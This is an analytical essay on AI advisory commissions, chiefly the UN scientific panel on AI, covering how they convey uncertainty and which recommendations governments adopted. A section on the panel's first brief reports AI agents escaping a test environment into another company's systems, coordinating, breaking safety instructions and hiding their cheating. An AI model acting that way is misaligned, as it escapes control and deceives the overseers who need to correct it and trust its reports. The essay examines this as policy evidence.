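Readers don't reliably understand the terms. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues published an experiment in which people read sentences from the climate panel's 2007 report and estimated the probabilities the terms were meant to convey. Their estimates were too close to 50 per cent. They took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 per cent and "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10. The estimates also varied with people's existing views about climate change. Budescu and other colleagues later repeated the experiment with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and found the same tendency.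 Printing the numbers beside the words in each sentence reduced the misunderstanding but did not remove it.

The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people tend to read the same probability word as a higher number when it describes a worse outcome. A reader could therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about extinction than in one about spam. An AI panel that gave probabilities only in words would run the greatest risk of misleading people about the dangers it considered most serious.

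AI panels could adopt the confidence ratings immediately, because these require only a judgement about the quality of evidence. The likelihood scale is harder to transfer. Climate scientists can test their models against decades of measurements and rely on fixed physical laws. AI researchers have only a few years of data about products that keep changing, and no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Forty experts could agree that loss of control is "unlikely" even though some meant 1 per cent and others 30.

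It would be better to use the scale for forecasts that people can check within a year or two, such as the length of task an agent will be able to finish, and to publish the full spread of members' estimates for catastrophes. Over several editions, readers would learn whether the writers' short forecasts deserved trust. Economists have shown that something like this is practical. In one survey cited by the UN panel, economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters estimated how fast productivity would grow in the United States. The economists' median for 2030 was about 1.2 per cent a year, rising to 1.9 or 2.0 per cent if AI advanced rapidly. The survey also showed that most of the disagreement was about the effects of a given level of AI, and little was about how capable AI would become.

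### The UN's advisers and their seven proposals

The UN's panel grew out of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Unlike the two scientific bodies, the advisory body could recommend policy, and it made seven proposals in September 2024. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) quoted its 39 members as writing that the technology "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone". They stopped short of asking for an international agency to regulate AI.

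| Proposal | Position since |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Created in August 2025 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Created at the same time, but meets yearly |
| Exchange for AI standards | Standards bodies opened a shared database in 2025 |
| Network for training and expertise | Secretary-General still preparing proposals on capacity in July 2026 |
| Global fund for AI | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
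| Framework for AI data | Working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN secretariat | Existing technology envoy's office became permanent, with a wider remit |

Governments endorsed the panel and the dialogue within days of the final report, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The advisers had proposed a scientific panel in their interim report, and Pouget and colleagues noted that negotiators were already discussing one that summer. The advisers deserve some credit for the idea, but by September many governments already intended to carry it out.

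Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN to produce a broad assessment over several years, with governments deeply involved, while independent scientists kept writing a quick yearly report on advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might weaken the focus on risk and fail to win governments' commitment. The UN created such a process anyway, so there are now two yearly, scientist-led reports, with the same person at or near the head of both.

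### Forty members and a divided vote

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 members for the UN scientific panel, and the General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Guterres said it would provide "rigorous, independent scientific insight" to all member states, whatever their technical capacity, according to Euronews (2026).

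The members serve for three years in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries. Two are American, although their government voted against the panel, and two are Chinese. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, co-chairs the panel with Bengio. Two other members had worked on national reports. Balaraman Ravindran chaired the Indian committee that advised against a separate AI law for now, and Joëlle Barral belonged to the French commission. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

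Ressa told reporters that members wrote their first assessment in about a month and a half. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published it on 1 July as a "preliminary report", with a fuller one to follow in 2027. The text shows signs of haste. In the summary, the members wrote that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the economics chapter they gave the year as 1940 and applied the figure only to the United States. They also affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous".

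The members also did not address a problem with their evidence on jobs. They cited a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They took the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is possible, but the studies also covered different groups of workers, so institutions may not explain the gap.

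They were more careful when they listed what they did not know. They could not say whether productivity gains on single tasks would add up to economy-wide gains, or how well existing AI rules worked. They accepted that AI was making it easier for people with little expertise to develop biological agents, but wrote that the extent of this risk was poorly understood. Readers can use this list to discount the more confident passages, and few of the national commissions offered anything as useful.

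### A panel that does not recommend

Journalists at the launch repeatedly asked why the panel had proposed nothing, and one asked why it had not called for an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the truth. He said the panel's work would become "very politicized" if it advised on policy. Ressa said the findings were usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because the panel had avoided recommendations.

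A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent years describing a danger in this way and "it didn't work". The objection has some force, since governments can praise an assessment and change nothing. But making recommendations would not have given the panel power over governments, and those that disliked the advice would have had a reason to dismiss the evidence. Still, the United States voted against the panel before it had published anything, which suggests that avoiding recommendations is not always enough to win a government's support.

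The members did give some advice. They wrote that AI agents represent a change that "demands action", and that the most urgent shift in governance was to regulate the systems that target and amplify content rather than individual posts. They also called for legal incentives for companies to build safer products. They described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists, which is mild wording but not entirely neutral coming from a UN panel.

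Findings are hard to keep separate from policy advice. "Current tests miss deceptive behaviour" is a finding, and most readers will infer that somebody should build better tests. But whether to pay for those tests, ban the models in the meantime or accept the risk is a political choice. The preliminary report moves from findings to policy advice where it ranks the remedies by urgency, because evidence about harm cannot by itself show that one remedy should come before another.

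### From "may" to "cannot"

The press release and the co-chairs' remarks were more alarming than the text they introduced. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) carried statements from the press release. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa predicted that humanity would miss the promised benefits if the world stayed on its present course. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page says the "central warning" is that safeguards "cannot keep pace". The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) then said that the window for governing AI was closing.

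| Subject | Text of the preliminary report | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Science "cannot guarantee" there will be no catastrophic harm (Bengio) |
| Safeguards | Evaluation and governance "are not keeping pace" | They "cannot keep pace" (panel's website) |
| Benefits | Gains "are not automatic" | On this course, humanity "will fail to realize the gains" (Ressa) |
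| Time left | The window for coordination "remains open" | The window "is closing" (The Next Web) |

The change from "are not" to "cannot" is the most serious, because it turns a criticism of present policy into a claim that no policy could succeed. The members had called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Bengio's remark about guarantees is accurate, but engineers can't guarantee that an aircraft will never crash either. They can say how often such aircraft crash, but nobody has a comparable figure for advanced AI.

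Ressa defended the stronger tone at the launch. She called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", arguing that 40 people who must agree will settle on what the most cautious of them can accept. That is plausible, but she also called the text "the minimum we all agree on", although the members had stated in a disclaimer that nobody was expected to endorse every point. Bengio was more careful when a reporter asked about urgency. He first said that progress might stall or might accelerate sharply as AI took over more AI research. As a researcher he was "agnostic" about forecasts that this could happen within two years, but he thought societies were unprepared for it.

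Guterres went further than either co-chair, as a politician can. In February he had asked for "less hype, less fear" about AI, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). At the July launch he told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported. The press release quoted him as saying that the cost of waiting was rising. A few days later Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a reprint of UN News interviews, attributed those words, and the sentences around them, to Ressa. This was probably an editing mistake, but it attributed a politician's call for action to a scientific panel's co-chair, although the UN had set up a separate dialogue for governments to discuss policy.

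### The brief on the OpenAI agents

The panel may also publish shorter briefs between its yearly reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was published on 21 September 2026 and concerned the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. In its online summary, the panel called the events one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a possible route to loss of human control.

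The paper reported that the agents had escaped, coordinated with one another and tried to hide their cheating without any person directing the individual steps. It separately explained how the same behaviour could become more dangerous in more capable agents, but gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It added that stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones.

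Both halves of that argument are sound. The incident proves that such behaviour can occur outside an artificial experiment, which sceptics could previously doubt. It is much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour occurs, because outsiders hear about the cases that companies disclose but don't know in how many runs nothing went wrong.

The brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), offers two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Both could be true, but they imply different remedies. Stronger barriers would largely fix careless security. But if training produces agents that look for ways around barriers, developers would also have to change the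 training, because a more capable agent may get past a barrier that stopped an earlier one.

The press release then concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A single incident that people managed to stop is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and the claim fits poorly with the statement, a few lines later, that the brief does not predict severe loss of control. Bengio said that a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did reach real systems, but they started in a company's tests.

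The headline of Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), another reprint from UN News, conflicted with the panel's policy of not making recommendations. The panel's brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent checks, as options for governments. But the headline had a basis in the press release, which twice quotes one member, Qinghua Lu, saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

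### Procedures, donors and employers

In June 2026, Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, set out the main procedural criticisms in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should set its procedures. At the climate panel, an assembly of all member states decides such matters, including rules on conflicts of interest. Developing countries had wanted the AI panel to have a modest link of this kind, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

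Oweke also noted that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. This is understandable, since a careful review of the OpenAI incident might have appeared after public interest had faded. But the first brief covered the most disputed and alarming subject in the field, and the panel released it as an "advance unedited version" when publicity was greatest, as world leaders were gathering in New York. The panel has promised to post corrected versions, but few of the people who read the headlines will return for them.

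By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They know things about AI development that academics do not. They may hesitate to criticise an employer, and although they are too few to win a vote, the group works by consensus, so a few members can soften a sentence. The preliminary report still strongly criticises the industry, including the charge that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", so if these members tried to protect their firms, they had limited success.

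The panel's funding has drawn more hostile attention. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* observed that the panel had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. It also observed that the panel had not explained how it managed members' interests or decided what to print when they disagreed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, and it isn't obvious which way they would bias the panel, since some of the industry's funders are also among the people most worried about AI. Publishing the amounts and each member's interests would take little effort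 and would let readers judge for themselves.

The September press release answered one of these doubts with the statement that the panel's findings were "not subject to UN review or approval". But it raised another by naming the UN's technology office as coordinator of the secretariat, with staff from two other UN bodies. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies.

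A less noticed problem is that the two scientific bodies overlap. Bengio led both projects, and the UN panel's discussion of the evidence dilemma cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which appears twice in the panel's references. A minister who reads the same warning in both may think a second group of scientists has confirmed it independently, when part of the second warning comes from the first. The UN panel still adds weight to the argument, because experts from many more countries examined it and put their names to it.

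### Geneva and the Secretary-General's deadline

The preliminary report came out on Wednesday, 1 July, which gave delegations two full working days to read it before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on Monday, 6 July. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the dialogue with El Salvador's Egriselda López, said beforehand that developing countries feared falling too far behind ever to catch up. López described the dialogue, which had no power to impose rules, as the first UN platform for discussing how to govern AI.

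The panel had tried to address the developing countries' concern. It reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent, and suggested that the Secretary-General's proposed fund might help other countries. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* replied that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models. The panel had made a similar point, warning that countries relying on foreign systems could gain access to AI but lose control over it.

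Its figures were soon out of date. The members had reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent when allowed to use tools. The next yearly report is due before the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Both the panel's findings and a summer of incidents that governments could hardly ignore supported his call, so it is hard to say how much the panel contributed. His term ends on 31 December, which leaves his successor to meet the deadline. The oversight he asked for would need powers the panel lacks, since its members cannot inspect a model or demand a company's records.

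## What separated adopted recommendations from ignored ones

By early December 2026, governments had turned some AI commissions' advice into law and had not acted on other advice. The main reports appear here roughly in order of how close their largest recommendation came to being adopted.

| Report | Danger named | Deadline | Treatment of uncertainty | Main request | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
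| EU expert group, 2019 | Harmful or distrusted AI | None | Noted disagreement without details | Ban on mass scoring, other red lines | Carried out: bans apply since 2025 |
| California experts, 2025 | Weapons, loss of control | None | Conditional warnings | Openness, checked by outsiders | In force since 2026, without compulsory outside checks |
| Indian committee, 2025 | Local harms, exclusion | None | Left room for later laws | Rely on existing law for now | Carried out |
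| Australian Productivity Commission, 2025 | Lost productivity | None | Called its estimate of gains uncertain | Pause the guardrails | Carried out, then partly reopened |
| US security commission, 2021 | Falling behind China | 2025 and 2031 | Admitted gaps, published no dissent | Money for research and chips | Chips begun, part reversed; research underfunded |
| Clifford's British plan, 2025 | Missing out on growth | None | Took the benefits as its premise | Computing power, growth zones | Funded and partly carried out |
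| Swedish commission, 2024 | Economic decline | 2025 budget, 2030 ranking | Declined to estimate total gains | SEK 11.5 billion over five years | Partly funded |
| French commission, 2024 | Economic decline | 2034 | Gave a range of gains | €5 billion a year | Small parts funded |
| British healthcare commission, 2026 | Outdated rules for medical AI | None | Wanted checks throughout a product's life | Regulation that continues after approval | Accepted in words |
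| Australian Medicare review, 2026 | Rogue AI agents | None | Findings unpublished | Consider compulsory incident reports | Accepted in words |
| British business committee, 2026 | AI outrunning control | None | Gave no probability | Legal powers over developers | Themes accepted in words; formal reply due in 2027 |
| House of Lords committee, 2024 | Misuse, lost competitiveness | 3 and 10 years | Gave odds in words | Compulsory tests for high-risk models | None |
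| Australian Senate committee, 2024 | Gaps in the law | None | Published dissents | An AI Act | None |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Weapons, loss of control | AGI by about 2030 | Called the timing "highly uncertain" | Licences, limits on computing power | None |
| US-China commission, 2024 | China reaching AGI first | None | Attached none to its request | Crash programme to build AGI | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025–26 | Misuse, loss of control | None | Reported splits among experts | None | Does not apply |
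| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Catastrophe, unequal benefits | None | Listed what it did not know | None, formally | Does not apply |

Two of the four reports at the top, the Indian one and the Productivity Commission's, advised against a new law, and a government can follow that advice by doing nothing. The reports that asked for action are therefore better evidence of what persuades a government to act.

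### Stronger alarm

The two most alarming sets of recommendations, both American and from 2024, rank last for adoption. The US security commission of 2021 is better evidence that alarm helps, since it warned of national defeat and Congress later spent tens of billions of dollars on chips. But Congress had enacted 19 of the commission's smaller proposals before the commission published its strongest language. California's experts mostly wrote "could" and "if", and the governor signed a law within four months of their report.

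Alarm may look less effective than it is, because reports that express it usually recommend bigger changes. Gladstone's plan needed a new agency with power over a whole industry, while Britain's healthcare commission wanted an existing regulator to expand its current work. Still, these cases suggest that alarm alone is not enough to get a large request adopted. An older example is the American commission on the urban riots of 1967, whose report blamed white society for creating the ghetto and sold more than two million copies but produced no significant changes in policy, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011).

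Psychologists have studied frightening messages much more thoroughly, though on individuals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 127 articles, with 27,372 participants, to compare people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommended action by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group would be ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The analysis found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. High fear worked no better than moderate fear in the 21 samples that compared them, but these were too few to rule out a modest difference either way.

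Messages about a danger worked better if they also told people what they could do about it. This can mean telling them that an action works (a vaccine prevents tetanus) or that they are able to take it (a secure password is easy to choose). *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, and found an overall effect of 0.31. Saying that the action works made the messages more effective, while saying that people are able to take it added little.

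Most AI commission reports contain little evidence that their remedies would work. The French commission estimated how much AI would add to growth, but not how much its own plan would add. The US-China commission never explained how an American crash programme would keep AGI under control.

There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to governments. Someone who is afraid of tetanus can get vaccinated that afternoon, but a frightened minister still has to get money from the finance ministry, win a majority in parliament and overcome objections from companies. Many of the experiments measured only attitudes or intentions, which is like recording that a government said it accepted a recommendation. About half of Bigsby and Albarracín's samples were people aged 18 to 22, and 80 per cent of the messages were about health. The effect was close to zero for messages about the environment,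 where one person's action rarely removes the danger.

### Race framing and harm framing

Governments adopted some recommendations under each framing and not others. Among the proposals framed as a race, American chips received billions of dollars and much of Clifford's plan was adopted, but Congress ignored the AGI programme. Among those framed around harm, the EU's prohibitions and California's law were enacted, but Gladstone's licences and the Australian senators' AI Act were not. The French and Swedish commissions, whose fear of decline is a milder form of race framing, each got part of what they wanted.

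The top two requests in the US-China commission's report went to the same Congress, and both came with a warning about China. Congress ended the duty exemption for cheap parcels but did not fund a race to AGI, so the warnings cannot explain why it adopted only one of the requests.

Framing seems to have more effect on which remedy a government considers than on whether it adopts that remedy. Reports that warn of losing an AI race mostly ask for money, which the likely recipients support, while reports that warn of harm mostly ask for rules, which tend to meet opposition. Even if governments adopted more recommendations from the race reports across a larger number of cases, the reason might be that subsidies are easier to pass than regulations.

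Research on other commissions does little to explain why some recommendations are adopted and others ignored. In *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), the political scientist Erik Dahl remarked that Jordan Tama's major study of American security commissions did not directly consider how the commissions framed their recommendations. He wondered whether a few simple proposals win more support than a long list. Tama replied that he had no clear evidence that shorter lists did better. He still advised commissions to highlight their most important proposals because, he said, journalists and legislators rarely discussed more than a handful from any report.

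### Ready-made laws and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The best evidence that drafting and persistence help comes from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, the cyber defence panel that Congress created alongside the AI security commission. Its 14 members included four sitting legislators and four executive branch officials. It published 82 recommendations in March 2020, and its staff turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft legislation.

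*Recipe for Success* (2025), published by FDD, the think tank that hosts the commission's successor project, credits much of the commission's success to these drafts and to the legislators among its members. FCW (2020), a trade magazine, reported that the co-chairman, Senator Angus King, sponsored or co-sponsored 18 amendments to that year's defence act, and that Representative Jim Langevin was involved in at least 16. The commission was also lucky, because the pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying and legislators looking for something to put in the act could use its drafts.

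The successor project, CSC 2.0, has continued the commission's yearly scorecards. The figures here cover the original 82 recommendations.

| Year | Implemented | Nearly or partly implemented | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 35% |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 59% |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 68% |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 79% |
| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 70% |

*2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) rounded the total to about 80 per cent. A year later, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) reported the first substantial reversal, with about a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations losing that status. The commission had wanted to strengthen a centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats, but the director of national intelligence had announced its closure. The Trump administration had also proposed cutting the budget of the main civilian cyber defence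 agency by nearly 17 per cent.

The scorecards count a recommendation as implemented once Congress has passed it, the president has ordered it or the government has taken some other definitive action. The next category can include a proposal in a bill that looks likely to pass. The 80 per cent therefore measured enactment more than effect. Putting a reform into law did not always protect it. Congress had written the State Department's cyber bureau into law, but a reorganisation scattered its experts and took away resources. The office of the national cyber director, which Congress created in the 2021 defence act, survived the change of president.

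The AI security commission had its best early results in the same way. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber Solarium leaders urge focus on infrastructure resiliency, support for oversight agencies* (2024) reported that both commissions had tailored model legislation to the annual defence act. Congress passes that act every year, which gives drafted legislation a regular route into law. Persistence mattered in France too, where a member of the commission pursued his proposed fund until it was funded.

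Drafting legislation doesn't explain the other successes. The European and Californian experts wrote no bills and still saw laws passed. The AI security commission supplied text for most of its proposals, but its proposal for a White House technology council got no further than a bill. Drafting seems to help most when a bill is already advancing and few people object to the addition. The Solarium commission also succeeded partly because it chose requests that Congress might grant. One of its directors told FDD that staff wrote every recommendation "with political compromise in mind".

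### A sponsor who already wanted the policy

Adopted recommendations usually matched what politicians already wanted, and this explanation fits more of the cases than any other. British ministers already wanted growth from AI when they appointed Clifford, and wider use of AI in hospitals when they set up the healthcare commission. The Australian treasurer asked an economic agency about productivity and got advice that suited a government worried about it. American chip subsidies and export controls had supporters before the security commission reported, and Senator Wiener had proposed most of California's law before the governor's experts started work.

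A policy could fail even with a willing sponsor. The sponsor had to stay in office and want the policy more than opponents wanted to stop it. The Labour Party promised a British law on frontier AI without needing a commission to persuade it, but didn't introduce one. Clifford's copyright reform had ministers' support but stalled when musicians and newspapers fought it. Australia's guardrails lost their sponsor in a cabinet reshuffle, and the American chip research centre lost its sponsor when the administration changed.

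If this explanation is right, many successful commissions changed less than their adoption rates suggest, because the sponsor might have acted anyway. *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (Tama, 2011) describes a case where it seems unlikely that the sponsor would have done so. In 2004 President George W. Bush set up a commission on the failed intelligence about Iraqi weapons, mainly to relieve political pressure. The commission proposed merging the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism divisions into one service and reorganising part of the justice department. The White House had not considered changes on this scale, and the FBI's director opposed the merger. Bush endorsed both proposals, and one of his advisers pressed the agencies to act on the commission's recommendations. Officials at both organisations later told Tama that the changes happened because of the commission.

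Testimony like this, from people inside the agencies that had to change, is more convincing than a commission's own account of its influence. The AI cases have very little of it. The closest example is probably Governor Newsom's shift from vetoing to signing, though the bill had also changed.

A commission's proposals may also gain a political sponsor later. Bush rejected the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group in 2006, but Barack Obama, then a senator preparing to run for president, based his plan for ending the war on them, according to Tama's reply in Holsti and colleagues.

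### A crisis after publication

In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission, a panel on American national security, warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was "likely over the next quarter-century". Journalists and the new administration largely ignored it. Eight months later terrorists destroyed the World Trade Center. Legislators now needed a plan, and the commission had already written one. Senator Joseph Lieberman called its co-chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal, and in November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security.

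Several AI proposals also benefited from well-timed events. The EU's experts had written about long-term risks in 2018, and legislators added rules on the most powerful models after ChatGPT appeared. A chip shortage helped the American subsidies, and the Medicare breach revived the idea of an Australian AI regulator.

But a crisis of the kind a commission warned about doesn't always lead governments to adopt its recommendations. DeepSeek's R1 model was close to the sort of Chinese surprise that Kuiken had told his colleagues to expect, yet Congress still didn't fund an AGI programme. After the incidents of 2026, British ministers put money into cyber defence but continued to resist a frontier AI law. California passed its law without a disaster to prompt it.

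To test how important crises were, Tama studied all 51 American national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He checked whether the government had adopted their main recommendations within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, mostly commission participants and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact from one to five. The 9/11 Commission had the highest average, 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces had the lowest, 1.33. The median was 2.95.

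Commissions had more influence if a disaster or scandal had led to their creation, if the executive branch had appointed them, or if their task was narrow. According to FDD's summary, executive commissions formed after a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented, while commissions without a crisis generally had about 31 per cent fully adopted. Political credibility mattered more than technical expertise. These crises came before the commissions, so the statistics don't directly show what happens when a crisis follows a report's publication. Hart-Rudman is better evidence for that, though it is only one case.

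In the decade before the 2001 attacks, the American government ignored many recommendations that addressed the right problems. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, examined a dozen unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism from that period, which made 340 recommendations (Zegart 2007). The government took no action on 268 of them, or 79 per cent, and fully implemented only 35, most of which proposed further study. Of the 340 recommendations, 84 per cent dealt with just four problems that in retrospect were the right ones to address, including poor sharing of information.

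Tama attributes the disagreement partly to method, since Zegart required the government to carry out a proposal and he required only that it adopt one. The period also matters, because most of the studies in the 1990s did not follow a major crisis. Older research is also mixed. Thomas Wolanin found in 1975 that the government had acted on an important recommendation from about half of 99 American commissions. *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (Michael Warner and Kenneth McDonald, 2005) reviewed 14 official intelligence studies, and by Tama's account four of them led to important reforms.

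By Tama's criteria, the Solarium and AI security commissions should have struggled, because Congress created them, their tasks were broad and no particular disaster had prompted them. Their early success suggests that drafting laws and lobbying persistently can partly make up for the lack of a crisis, at least for proposals that fit into a defence act.

### Fifteen reports and too many explanations

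These comparisons can weaken an explanation but not prove one. Five explanations that each either apply or don't can combine in 32 ways, and only 15 of the reports made requests that a government could adopt. The explanations also overlap, because a government that wants a policy is more likely to appoint sympathetic members, who are more likely to write calmly and ask for something manageable. Comparing 15 reports therefore can't separate the effect of the sponsor from the effect of the tone.

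These reports are also a selective sample. They are well known because they alarmed people, led to laws or publicly disappointed their supporters, and a dull report that a ministry quietly ignored is harder to find. Tama avoided this problem by including every commission in his field and period, but politicians still decide whether to appoint a commission. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010) describes that decision after a crisis as a conflict between learning lessons and political survival, since an inquiry can threaten the people who appoint it. Governments that appoint one may therefore differ from those that don't.

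Many adoption figures also come from the commissions themselves. In December 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) counted 26 of its recommendations in that year's defence act. Another of its announcements gave 25, and FDD later gave 22. In December 2023 the Office of Senator Angus King (2023) announced that 58 of the 82 recommendations would be law once the president signed the new defence act. Nine months later the scorecard listed 39 as implemented. Some of the gap may come from laws that covered only part of a recommendation. FDD's statement in October 2025 that three-quarters "have been implemented" is harder to excuse, because that month's scorecard put the figure at 35 per cent, or 70 per cent with the partial cases. Still, the project deserves credit for reporting a bad year's results, which no AI commission has done.

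Independent ratings have their own weaknesses. Loch Johnson, who had worked for a 1990s commission on intelligence, objected in the roundtable that Tama scored it 2.78, below the 3.08 for a terrorism commission that had none of its main proposals adopted in the following year and a half. Tama had a median of six interviews per commission, and as few as two for some.

The biggest gap in the evidence is still what each government would have done without the report. Interviews with reluctant officials, like Tama's, come closest to showing this, but few are public for the AI cases.

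### The proposal for a new American commission

In October 2026 Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, called on Congress to create a bipartisan commission on AI and give it six months to produce a first report. Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, wants its members to include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and of companies, among them AI developers. They would answer four questions:

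- what the federal government's role is, and what capabilities it needs
- what developers and users of AI must do, and how to enforce it
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China

Baird argues that commissions helped the government rethink its role after the Cold War and after the 2001 attacks. Neither commission was especially fast or free of trouble. The post-Cold War commission received the below-median score that Johnson disputed, and the 9/11 Commission published its proposals nearly three years after the attacks. The six-month precedent is a task force convened by the Markle Foundation, a private body that Baird used to run. The task force did not have to wait for Congress to choose its members.

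Time is the main practical difficulty. The AI security commission took seven to nine months to start work. At that pace, a commission created in January 2027 would start between August and October, and a report due six months later would arrive in 2028. Baird wants the new Congress to be ready to act by the spring. Mark Montgomery, who directed the Solarium commission's staff, told FDD that many commissions spend 12 to 18 months on what should take two. Congressional leaders could save time by agreeing on members and a staff director before the law passes. Baird thinks independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews should not wait, and Congress could adopt both without a commission.

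The four questions cover most of AI policy, and Tama's results favour a narrower task. A better first assignment might be to decide when a developer must report an incident and who may inspect its models. Legislators know that problem from the incidents of 2026, and the members could draft a bill on it in six months. They could take up alliances and longer-term risks afterwards, so that detailed proposals are ready if a crisis makes Congress want them.

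Sitting legislators would help pass a bill, as they did for the Solarium commission. But 12 of the 18 members of President Obama's 2010 commission on the federal debt were serving in Congress, and only 11 of the 18 approved its final proposals. Tama blamed this partly on party pressure on legislators. The Solarium commission had four legislators among its 14 members, all four with moderate reputations, and cybersecurity did not yet divide the parties. AI may already divide them more than cybersecurity did in 2019, which is a reason to appoint a few committee chairs and fill most of the seats with people from outside Congress.

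Developers have knowledge the commission will need, but they can testify without having a vote. If Congress appoints some, it could publish their financial interests and require them to abstain where their companies stand to gain, as Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chose to do on the AI security commission. Congress could also ask its auditors, the Government Accountability Office, to track the recommendations for several years after the commission closes. The auditors should count money spent, staff hired and powers used separately from laws passed, and record anything a later administration reverses.

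Unanimous reports have more influence, in Tama's account, and commission members know it. Samantha Ravich, a Solarium commissioner, told FDD that the members had weighed whether a divisive issue was worth including if it would produce minority views for critics to exploit. On AI risk, leaving out divisive issues could hide what Congress most needs to know, which is how much informed people disagree about the danger. Members could instead agree on a short list of measures and each publish their own estimate of the main risks, with dates. A commissioner who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely and one who expects it within ten years could both sign a proposal for compulsory incident reports.
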